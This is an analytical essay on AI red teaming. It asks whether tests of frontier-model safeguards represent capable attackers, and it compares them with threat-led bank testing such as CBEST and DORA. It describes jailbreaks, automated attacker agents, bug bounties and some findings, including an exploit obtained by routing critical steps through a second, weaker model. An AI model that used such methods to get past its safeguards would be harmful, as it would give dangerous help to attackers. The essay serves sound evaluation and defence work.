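# Do AI Red Teams Represent Capable Attackers? Setting Scope, Staffing and Effort from a Threat Model

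## What a red team is and how an attacker can be described

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out what a real attacker could do. AI developers and governments commission these attacks on frontier models, the most capable models of the day, both before and after release. Suppose three contractors spend a week trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and fail. A group of ten specialists with six months might still succeed. They could put in about 260 person-weeks, compared with the contractors' three, and may know things the contractors would not learn however long they worked.

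Tests much shorter than six months are common. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on AI red teaming, 38 of which relied on human testers. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security practitioners. A half-hour test by lay people may be a fair imitation of a curious user with a free evening, but it is a poor imitation of an organised group. A report stating only that "red teamers found nothing" would not show which of these attackers the test represented.

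### The basic terms

The term "red team" has an established meaning in computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *red team*, defines it as a group authorised to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organisation's defences. Under NIST's entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the defenders, called the blue team, must defend against the red team "over a significant period of time" and in realistic working conditions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) calls emulating adversaries the defining feature of red teaming.

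The term has a looser meaning in AI. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes red teaming as a systematic search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse". That definition doesn't mention an adversary, so a team can meet it without deciding which attacker to imitate. If the team then finds nothing, nobody can say which attackers would also have failed. In the stricter sense, a red team consists of people or AI systems who attack a system, with permission, to learn what a real attacker could do.

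A penetration test is usually narrower. Testers look for exploitable weaknesses, often in a single system in isolation. According to the US government standard reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, such a test can measure how well a system resists adversaries "within specified constraints", which include time, resources and skills. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets out more demanding tests for financial firms, criticises ordinary penetration tests for leaving out the full course of a targeted attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology. Regulators therefore require some large banks to undergo threat-led penetration testing, which is longer and covert, under schemes such as CBEST in the UK and the DORA rules in the EU.

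A threat actor is a real person, group or state that might attack. A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they have and which routes they could take. In principle, the threat model comes first, and the red team then plays one of the threat actors in it.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that keep an AI model from helping with serious harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. It is easy to confuse with jailbreaking because both make a model do more than it did at first. But elicitation matters even when there are no safeguards to overcome, because a model may still perform badly for someone who asks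 clumsy questions and gives it no tools.

### Three tests that share a name

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. The "attacker" is a would-be user, such as someone seeking advice on making a weapon, who does not need to break into anything. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes domain experts who probe how well a model can plan experiments, tell good ideas from bad ones or serve as a laboratory assistant. Developers call this work expert red teaming. If the experts got little dangerous help, that would show that the model gives little to the kind of person they stood in for, provided that this person could not draw out more than the experts did.

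That proviso is important. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, under which evaluators try to approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could extract. But OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since prompting methods and tools keep improving. The answer also depends on the attacker. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state programme has laboratories and staff, so it can use help that a novice could not.

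A safeguard test checks whether an attacker can get past a deployed model's safeguards. The attacker is typically a customer with an ordinary account who wants forbidden help and is willing to put effort into getting it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, capability evaluations assess whether protective measures are necessary, and this kind of red teaming assesses whether they are sufficient.

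When a red team finds no way past a model's safeguards, the result is best read as a minimum estimate of what a successful attack would cost. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI compares models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Where its testers found none, it reports a statistical lower bound on what one would cost, if one exists. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also measures the cost of evading safeguards. Its red team may include contractors, employees or outside users, and the evaluation produces a separate cost curve for each member. Separate curves matter because each estimate applies only to attackers about as efficient as the tester it came from, and a more talented attacker may succeed at a lower cost.

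The security test targets the developer's own systems, especially the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The attacker here is a thief, spy, saboteur or disloyal employee who may never prompt the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or bans and can train it to stop refusing requests. A clean result would show that one team, from one starting point, did not reach the weights or disrupt important work in the time it had.

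How far such a result extends depends on the team's quality. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge that companies can buy tests that imitate persistent criminal or other non-state groups and some leading hacking organisations, but that no commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states. They also warn that firms often give red teams too few resources or restrict what they may attack, which can produce a false sense of security. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and could gain from the tougher specifications they propose. They disclose this conflict, and independent reviewers checked the paper with it in mind. The judgement about commercial services rests on expert opinion, not on a direct comparison of vendors with state hackers.

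Real attackers do not limit themselves to one part of this three-way division. Sinha and colleagues write that adversaries follow the path of least resistance, so strong safeguards give little protection if the weights are easy to steal. Researchers, however, tend to study the parts separately. Sinha and colleagues describe an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional security red teams. Every paper in the AI group involved an attack on an AI component, and none in the conventional group did. Neither literature would fully cover an attack that starts with a stolen employee password and ends with a model stripped of its refusals.

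### How attackers differ

Several authors have listed what a description of an attacker should contain. Zhang proposes six attributes, each with graded tiers: technical sophistication with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) adds access, whether the attacker knows which model they are attacking, and whether they can make repeated attempts. The ECB adds the law, which constrains testers but not criminals. Together the lists yield eight dimensions.

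| Dimension | What varies | How a test can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Ability with AI, and separately with biology, chemistry or hacking | Recruit people who have it |
| Number of people | From one person to an institution with specialist departments | Pay for a larger and more varied team |
| Money | From pocket money to tens of millions of dollars | Spend it, or supply what it would buy |
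| Time | From hours to years | Run a longer test, or supply what the time would yield |
| Starting access | An ordinary account, staff credentials, a copy of the weights | Grant it |
| Number of attempts | A few tries before a ban, or as many as the attacker likes | Raise or remove the limits |
| Knowledge of the target | An outsider's guesses, or internal documents | Hand over the documents |
| Readiness to break the law | None, or theft, bribery and threats | Supply what the crime would yield |

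An attacker's starting access, number of attempts and knowledge of the target are easy to imitate because the organisation under test controls them. It can open an account, suspend a ban or share a design document at little expense, though with some risk. Skill, people and time are expensive to match. Money falls in between, because a computing budget is simple to copy if someone will pay for it, but a private laboratory is not.

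Skill is the hardest attacker attribute to give a red team. Zhang draws on studies of weapons programmes which found that much of the relevant expertise is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and cannot pass it on in writing. Giving a contractor written protocols therefore does not give them a virologist's skill. Matching an attacker's headcount is also not enough. Larger organisations can divide labour among specialists, run several lines of work at once and recover from failures, so ten testers with the same background are a poor substitute for ten specialists.

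An organisation can often give testers what a real attacker would gain through extra time or lawbreaking. The ECB observes that real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits, while testers have limited time and must act legally and ethically. Knowledge of a firm's internal network is often the hardest thing to obtain lawfully, so the ECB lets the firm supply it if an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time and fewer legal and ethical limits. For tests that imitate the strongest states, Gekker and colleagues recommend giving testers more help, including insider credentials, physical access, full knowledge of the system, and the kind of network access that a secret software flaw would provide.

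A test can give the red team more than a real attacker would have. Wang and colleagues argue that realistic attacks on a model behind a developer's interface should assume a limited number of queries, because the developer can ban users and repair weaknesses. If the weights are public, the test should assume that the attacker can retrain the model. Unlimited attempts against a closed model are therefore more than most outsiders could make. If the model withstands them, the result is stronger evidence that it would withstand an outsider, but if the red team succeeds, the developer must still determine whether an outsider could have done the same before being stopped.

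### Convenient and representative adversaries

An adversary is representative if the tester chose it from the threat model, and convenient if the tester chose it because they had the resources to imitate it. The difference is whether the adversary or the resources are decided first. A manager who books three available contractors for a week, and only then asks which attackers they resemble, has chosen a convenient adversary, even if unintentionally.

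*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats red teaming as a way to estimate a quantity that the threat model defines, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker succeeds within a certain number of tries. If the attacker changes, the same number of failed attempts estimates a different quantity. Zhang goes further and holds that nobody can reliably interpret an evaluation that does not specify its actor. This seems right when a red team fails to break a model's safeguards, since a stronger attacker might still succeed. But it is too strong when the red team succeeds. If three contractors with ordinary accounts break the safeguards in a week, anyone who matches them in every dimension can presumably do so too, whoever the contractors were meant to represent.

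The representative attacker need not be rich. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 money. If the threat model concerns people like these, a small budget represents them accurately, and a successful multimillion-dollar attack may reveal little about what they could do.

But an attacker with little money can still be expensive to imitate. One of Zhang's sample profiles is a lone, radicalised graduate researcher with training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months to spare. Hiring a tester with the same training for those months would cost far more than $1,000. Months of preparation are also plausible. Of the 272 cases with usable dates in a US terrorism dataset that Zhang uses, only about one in five took ten days or less to plan. Those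 figures cover all preparation, most of which would not be spent on an AI model, so they do not directly determine how long a test should be. But they suggest that a week-long exercise can be too short to represent even an attacker with little money.

Past plots are also an imperfect guide to future ones, particularly when the weapon is different. Zhang's examples from the European analysis include an attempted train bombing, whereas the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars. A developer that worries about both a lone researcher and a group like Aum Shinrikyo has two representative adversaries. If a red team imitating the researcher finds no problems, the developer still doesn't know whether the group would succeed.

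## How banks are tested against simulated attackers

Banks face a version of this problem too. Since 2014, financial regulators have developed tests in which one team identifies who might attack a particular bank, and another imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems. The second team must base its plan on the first team's findings, so it can't just use the techniques it is best at.

### Why regulators wanted more than penetration tests

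In June 2013 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that the authorities improve and test the core UK financial system's resilience to cyber attack. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK financial regulator, began with a questionnaire for the largest banks, payment systems, clearing houses and exchanges. Gracie (2014), then an executive director at the Bank, introduced its new testing scheme, CBEST, in *Managing cyber risk*. Gracie explained that the questionnaire was a self-assessment, so the Bank still needed to know how the answers compared with reality.

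Gracie also argued that cyber risk is "not a game against nature". Unlike fires and floods, attackers choose their targets and change their methods when defences improve. Some will get in, so a bank has to notice intruders and respond to them, as well as try to keep them out.

An ordinary penetration test is a poor measure of that ability. Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong (2019) compared red team schemes in several countries in *Varying shades of red*, written for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute. They note that a penetration test involves the defenders from the start and usually lasts weeks, whereas a red team test lasts months and the defenders do not know about it. Secrecy matters because security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the outcome, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation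 (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

Firms could already buy penetration tests in 2014. Gracie argued for a new scheme, CBEST, because it would build each test around a particular firm's main potential attackers, using intelligence from UK government agencies as well as commercial providers. Gracie expected the results to give a "direct readout" of a firm's ability to withstand the attacks most likely to harm financial stability.

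### From CBEST to DORA

CBEST began in May 2014 as a voluntary scheme, but Gracie later told the Bank's directors that participation was becoming "close to mandatory for the bigger firms", according to minutes quoted in *Mandatory cyber-testing just around the corner, says Bank* (Hamblin, 2015).

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), drew on CBEST when it started its scheme, TIBER, in February 2016. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019) describes an early worry that banks might be unwilling to undergo a daring test, because supervisors might take immediate measures against them if it exposed a serious weakness. DNB responded by keeping the TIBER team apart from its supervisors, who took no direct part in the tests. The supervisors received a summary of the outcome and looked at the bank's plan for repairs,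 but they could see more detailed results only on the bank's premises. DNB also underwent a test in the pilot round.

In the UK, supervisors ran the scheme. Hielkema and Kleijmeer believe the Dutch arrangement engaged the industry more closely. Both worked at DNB, and Hielkema directed the division that housed TIBER, so they are judging it as insiders. The underlying concern is still reasonable, because a bank that expects punishment for whatever the testers find has a reason to want weak testers.

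The ECB and national central banks launched a common European framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. That October, the G-7 (2018) published non-binding principles for threat-led penetration testing. The principles define it as a controlled attempt to compromise a firm's resilience by simulating the methods of real threat actors, using intelligence about that firm. They also cover the work around the attack, from setting the scope to sharing anonymised lessons with other firms. By 2019 Hong Kong, Singapore and Saudi Arabia had schemes too, and Kleijmeer and colleagues found the same basic steps in all the schemes they compared.

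The EU then wrote the approach into law through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The Commission's 2025 regulation sets the detailed rules and deliberately mirrors TIBER-EU, which firms may still use where it is consistent with DORA. DNB's *ART framework* (2026) for advanced red teaming adapts material from CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme, and aligns its definitions with those of DORA testing.

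### One CBEST test from start to finish

The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a 2024 guide for participants, divides a test into four phases. Initiation takes about 6 weeks, threat intelligence about 10, penetration testing about 14 and closure about 4. The total is about eight months, but the average project takes nine to twelve. Projects can be delayed because banks are slow to hire providers, or because suitable providers may be busy. The Bank of England tells firms not to treat these figures as a fixed plan, because the scope should determine how long the test lasts.

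In an invented example, a regulator writes to a bank to request a test. The bank sets up a small control team, the only staff who know about the test, and gives the project a code name unrelated to the bank's name. The regulator then names customer payments as the important business service to test. An important business service is one whose disruption could threaten financial stability or the firm itself, or cause intolerable harm to clients. The control team proposes the computer systems that payments depend on and gives its reasons. The regulator and the control team then agree on what the testers will try to do to those systems, such as altering payment instructions.

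Next the bank hires two accredited, independent providers, one for intelligence and one for the attack. Their contracts must be in place before any work starts. Without proper permission, the testers could break the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's law against hacking.

The intelligence provider first studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for exposed systems and for information the bank has published or accidentally leaked. It tries to avoid direct contact with the bank's systems, since this could alert the defenders. It then assesses which threat actors could plausibly attack the bank, and writes scenarios around the most serious ones. The scenarios are fictional, but they draw on real attacks and focus on probable ones. The provider must always consider malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers. In the example, it might identify a criminal group that often breaks in through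 suppliers, and write a scenario in which the group uses a software company's access to reach the payments system.

All parties then attend a three-hour workshop, where the regulator comments on the intelligence and the testers present a draft plan. If the intelligence provider has already found a major vulnerability, the bank can repair it straight away. The testers may still simulate the vulnerability later, so the early repair does not put them at a disadvantage.

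The testers attack live systems unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. Their targets, called flags, correspond to the simulated attackers' goals. The testers regularly update the control team and the regulator, usually weekly. If progress is slow, they may receive help, called a leg-up, to reach the next stage. The control team can halt the test if it might damage a system or disrupt a service. The blue team has to respond as it would to a real intrusion.

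Afterwards the testers interview the defenders and assess how well they detected and responded to the attack. They also tell the control team and the regulator how far they got in each scenario. A CBEST test has no pass or fail result, but the bank then draws up a remediation plan, and the regulator tracks the repairs for six to twelve months or longer.

### The golden thread

The Bank of England uses the term "golden thread" for the link between the threat, the service at risk and the test. The testers' plan must trace each step to a scenario in the intelligence report and to a system that supports one of the named services. In the example, the testers might try to enter the bank's network through a supplier's account. They could justify this step on the grounds that the criminal group has used suppliers before and that the account would help the testers reach the payments system. An attack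 on the bank's recruitment website would belong in the plan only if it led towards payments.

This requirement guards against a bias that skilled testers can have. Kleijmeer and colleagues warn that a red team may demonstrate what it is good at instead of imitating real threat actors. Hielkema and Kleijmeer give a similar reason for having separate teams handle the intelligence and the attack. If testers wrote their own scenarios, they could choose attackers who share their habits rather than representative ones.

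The golden thread does not ensure that the testers are as skilled as the attackers they imitate. The bank hires its testers before the intelligence provider has profiled any attackers, so it cannot choose them for a particular scenario. Accreditation sets a general standard, but an accredited team could still carry out every step of a plan modelled on a state hacking group less skilfully than the group would.

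Some plausible attacks also fall outside the test. In CBEST, these may include physical attacks and attempts to overwhelm a system with traffic. The bank may let testers reach a position from which they could launch a destructive attack, as long as they stop there. TIBER is broader in one respect, since Hielkema and Kleijmeer describe its tests as combining physical, human and digital methods.

### Where the EU rules differ

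CBEST and DORA tests follow a similar course, but DORA fixes more of the details in law.

| | CBEST (UK) | DORA testing (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Those the regulator asks, sometimes after an incident, plus volunteers it accepts | Those that meet legal criteria, unless the authority exempts them |
| Scenarios | The regulator reviews and agrees them at a workshop | The bank selects at least three, and the authority approves the intelligence report |
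| Intelligence | About 10 weeks, including workshops and a draft test plan | Typically about 4 weeks of gathering |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review, with no fixed minimum | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
| Work with the defenders afterwards | Interviews and an assessment of their response | A joint replay and a further exercise |

The legal criteria cover systemically important banks, central counterparties (which stand between the two sides of financial trades) and the largest insurers and trading venues. They also cover payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt a firm if its importance and risks do not justify a test. The Commission restricts testing because the tests are complex and carry risks, including system crashes and data loss.

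In both schemes an authority examines the scenarios before the attack begins. Under DORA it must also formally approve the scope, the intelligence report and the testers' plan, so a bank that wanted an easy test would need its approval for all three documents.

The attack times are not directly comparable. CBEST's 14 weeks include final planning, the assessment of the defenders and the review, so the attack itself is shorter. DORA's 12 weeks cover only the active attack, although in exceptional circumstances part of that time may be a joint exercise with the defenders. DORA's rules therefore require a longer attack, though an individual CBEST test could still exceed the EU minimum.

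DORA also requires testers and defenders to replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end, after each side has written a report. They go through what the testers did and how the defenders reacted, and hold a joint exercise, which can cover attacks the testers had been unable to try. Hielkema and Kleijmeer report that both sides found such replays very helpful in the Dutch tests. If testers reached the payments system unnoticed, for example, comparing the two sides' accounts can help show whether the testers were exceptionally stealthy or the bank had set up its alarms badly.

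### What the 2025 tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments of firms including banks, insurers, asset managers and financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems. The most common simulated attackers included highly capable state actors, organised criminal groups and malicious insiders. Scenarios most often involved a compromised supplier, deception of staff or an insider.

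The Bank counted 469 successful tactics across these tests, or about 36 per assessment. It does not report how many attempts failed, so a success rate cannot be calculated. The total also does not show how the successes were spread across firms or simulated attackers, and one long intrusion could account for many of them.

Most of the weaknesses the Bank lists are basic, and it calls some of them foundational. Some firms had not updated their systems or had configured them inconsistently. Others allowed weak passwords, or had staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Testers also exploited help desks that barely checked callers' identities, accounts with unnecessarily broad access, and monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack.

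Testers playing elite state hackers may have succeeded through weak passwords because elite hackers do the same. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre contributed examples to the Bank's publication. Volt Typhoon, a highly capable group that has targeted critical infrastructure in the US, relies on valid login details and uses tools already present on its victims' networks. Scattered Spider, a criminal group, has persuaded help desks to reset passwords. These examples suggest that a simple attack can faithfully imitate a capable attacker. They also fit Sinha and colleagues' observation that adversaries follow the path of least resistance.

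Another possibility is that the testers took the easy route, so the tests revealed little about defences against advanced techniques. Testers with a deadline and a list of flags have good reason to take the quickest path. The Bank describes highly capable attackers as using previously unknown software flaws, custom malware and AI-driven automation. The Bank's summary of the techniques used in the 2025 tests includes neither unknown flaws nor AI-driven automation, though it is not exhaustive. Some of the techniques, such as loading malicious code through trusted applications, did require expertise.

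Both explanations can be true. An attacker who knows of a rare software flaw has little reason to use it on a bank whose passwords are in a shared spreadsheet. If testers get in with those passwords, the bank learns that it is vulnerable to attackers of modest skill, and therefore to advanced ones, but not whether it could stop an advanced attacker once it has secured the passwords. The Bank publishes only an anonymous summary, which does not settle the matter. More detailed results would help, especially from firms that had few basic weaknesses, as would knowing which routes the testers tried first and how often they needed leg-ups.

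The summary may also make basic weaknesses more prominent than they were in the tests, because the Bank publishes it so that other firms can learn from the results. Almost any firm can learn from a finding about a weak password policy, but details of an obscure flaw in one bank's payment software would help few others and could be dangerous to reveal.

DNB added a "Scenario X" to TIBER to allow more inventive attacks. It gives the red team more freedom, including to use methods that nobody has yet seen but that might plausibly appear in future. DORA allows one forward-looking scenario like this per test. Such scenarios let testers go beyond the known habits of existing groups, though the result still depends on the testers' skill.

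### Attackers with more time and fewer rules

The Bank of England and the ECB both acknowledge that real attackers may have months to prepare and face fewer legal and ethical limits than testers. The Bank of England also acknowledges that this difference can make realistic scenarios hard to create.

CBEST partly compensates for this by having the bank give the intelligence provider information about its organisation, its systems and recent attacks. It also addresses the problem after the test, at a review workshop where the testers give their opinion on what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. This opinion helps protect against false comfort, especially when the testers failed to capture a flag, but it is untested because nobody carried out the further attack.

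Gracie's "direct readout" was therefore too optimistic. Any conclusion about a state group with a year to prepare has to be extrapolated from what one team achieved in a limited number of weeks.

Under DORA, an external red team must have at least three members, so a 12-week attack amounts to at least 36 person-weeks if they all work full time. That minimum is twelve times the effort of three contractors who spend a week attacking an AI model, but only about a seventh of the 260 person-weeks available to ten specialists with six months. Leg-ups and inside information make up for some of the shortfall.

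### Cost and effectiveness

Independent figures on cost are hard to find. Kleijmeer and colleagues call the tests "quite resource-intensive" but give no price. The bank pays two specialist providers and takes senior staff away from other work, and in some schemes the authority also assigns people to manage each test. During its pilot round, DNB arranged for general intelligence about threats to the financial sector to be gathered centrally, so that each bank did not have to buy its own. Hielkema and Kleijmeer report that this reduced costs but do not say by how much.

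Evidence on whether tested firms become safer is also thin, and much of it comes from the authorities that run the schemes. Kleijmeer and colleagues gathered information from eight financial authorities and a few private experts. The authorities reported that tests revealed blind spots, led to repairs and made boards take more responsibility for cyber risk. One said that the tests uncovered problems that its assessments of firms' maturity had missed. This is reasonable evidence that red teams find weaknesses, but nobody in the study measured whether tested firms later suffered fewer successful attacks.

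Finding a weakness makes a firm safer only if the firm repairs it, and repair does not follow automatically. Kleijmeer and colleagues observe that most firms may already struggle to fix all the problems found in their own tests, let alone act on lessons from other firms. In its 2025 findings, the Bank of England urges firms to check that their repairs work and reduce their exposure, rather than just record that they have made them.

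Basic weaknesses have also remained common for a long time. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked the scheme's tenth anniversary, and in the guide from the same year the Bank already stressed basic cyber hygiene. The 2025 tests found basic weaknesses again. This does not prove that CBEST is ineffective, because different firms may be tested in different years, and good testers will look for the weakest remaining point however much a bank has improved.

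Simply comparing tested and untested firms would be misleading. Regulators select the most important firms, which are probably also attractive targets, and they sometimes request a test because a firm has already had an incident. Tested firms might therefore suffer more attacks even if the tests help them.

Repeated tests of the same firm would be more informative. Dutch authorities planned a second round for all core financial institutions between 2019 and 2021. Repeated tests are still hard to compare, because threats change and each test has its own scenarios. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testing providers, since a new team brings different methods. If the new team gets less far than the old one, this may be because the bank has become stronger or because the new team is weaker.

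## Whom AI red teams simulate today

The firms that Anthropic hired to test its model Claude Fable 5 began with a list of tasks, whereas a bank's testers begin with a profile of the attackers they must imitate. The tasks included writing ransomware and compromising a target system, and the firms had to get the model to complete them despite its safeguards. Anthropic describes this testing in the model's June 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities, risks and tests.

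Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted organisations, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations) detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if the testers failed, the likely cause was the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the model.

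This is a sensible way to test a barrier, but a task list specifies only the attacker's goal, not how skilled the attacker is or how long they will keep trying. At launch, Anthropic said it expected attempts from adversaries such as those "who could financially gain from cyberattacks", in a passage quoted by SecurityWeek. But its system card says the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by "top red team experts", which leaves readers to work out which criminals such a team resembles.

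### Contract testers

The contractors spent from hours to days attacking Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs found one approach that let it exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It spent roughly five more days looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a single ransomware task and failed. ALICE could not get the model to complete any of its tasks, but Anthropic does not report how long ALICE tried. Most of this work was on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

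Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, gives more precise figures. It reports that Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on the model and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and got no complete, working exploit from the model alone. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts, some of them automated, and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon.

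In four sessions, however, Trajectory Labs finished with a working exploit because it used a second, less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic plays down these cases because it expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. That may be right, but Anthropic reports no comparison. A comparison would be worth running, because a real attacker can use as many models as they like.

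At 40 hours a week, 74 hours is just under two person-weeks. The EU's DORA rules imply at least 36 person-weeks for a bank, about twenty times as much. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5.1 tests does not include the contractors' number, pay or backgrounds, and it does not identify a specific attacker. At most, a reader can infer that competent professionals with a week or two would probably struggle to misuse the model for these tasks.

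The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November. That left little time before release, but the amount of work done in those 18 days could differ greatly depending on how many people took part.

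SecureBio had much more access than an ordinary customer. OpenAI supplied one version of the model with all production safeguards, one with the biological classifiers switched off, and an unreleased one with no biological safeguards, so SecureBio could examine each layer of defence separately. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

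The versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout. A team limited to a customer's access would have seen only refusals and missed that one of the layers was barely working. Because the testers had more access than a typical attacker, the test was more informative about a stronger attacker who might find a way past the classifiers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on threat modelling, including a part on biological and chemical threats. To create a link like the Bank of England's golden thread, a developer would also have to show which tester played which attacker in the threat model.

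Capability evaluations can imitate a skilled attacker more closely. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a biology exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding task with help from Mythos 5.2. One of the two scenarios concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and a team of phage experts wrote the highest-rated report. Of the 16 participants in that scenario, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

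These participants had the kind of specialist training that a weapons programme would look for, and they used the version of the model with fewer biological safeguards. The exercise therefore fairly simulates an expert who already has access and can spend two working days on the task. It does not test whether such an expert could get past Fable's safeguards. The safeguard tests mostly use experts in attacking models or software. A real attacker who wanted a biological weapon might need both kinds of skill.

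### Automated attackers and known jailbreaks

AI agents, rather than people, now play the attacker in much of the testing. Anthropic built an agent that tries to make a protected model complete cyber tasks. It gets up to 400 exchanges per task, is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8, and 5% against Fable 5.

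According to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic instructs this agent to simulate a human red teamer. The agent therefore imitates people who are themselves supposed to imitate attackers. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, trained its own automated attacker partly on methods collected from its contestants. This attacker produced no working exploit against Fable 5.1 in 24 scenarios. It also asked the model 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on only two, both borderline.

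These programs can keep trying attacks without tiring, so they are reasonable stand-ins for a persistent amateur. They are less informative about attackers with original ideas, because they tend to reproduce what red teamers already know. This limit is not fixed. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

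Some tests are simpler still and reuse attacks that other people have found. One partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful one-message requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, has separate sections on "static" jailbreak evaluations and longer conversations. OpenAI also says it checks whether the model resists jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing and runs new rounds of automated red teaming.

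A fixed set of attacks represents someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet. This is probably the most common kind of attacker, and it would be careless not to test for it. Using a fixed set also lets developers compare models by a single number. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can adapt and try again needs only one approach that works, and the refusal rate does not measure how long it would take to find one.

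### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a developer offers money to people who can break a system and report how, and it may limit who takes part. Anthropic ran an influential one for its first constitutional classifiers, the forerunners of those in Fable 5. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

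The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week, with eight levels to beat. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The total effort was similar in both rounds, but only one ended in a clean result. Anthropic had changed the system and drawn a different crowd, so it's impossible to say which change mattered more. Total hours are a poor description of an attacker. The average was about 16 hours per person in the two-month round and about 11 in the public week, though some people surely did far more. Neither round was like a single team working for 3,000 hours, because a team can divide the work and build on its own discoveries.

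Anthropic and Gray Swan have since launched a bounty for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, with a public and a private part. By 5 June 2026 the public part had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks.

The public participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Only the private part of the bounty used Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. At the public rate of about 100 attempts an hour, 2,000 submissions would take only about 20 hours. The private testers may well have worked more slowly and carefully, so the true figure could be several times higher. Still, testers probably spent far less time on the released model than the headline figure of over 1,000 hours suggests. SecurityWeek described the programme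 as "spanning over 1,000 hours" and finding no universal jailbreaks, which a reader could easily take to mean 1,000 hours of attacks on Fable 5.

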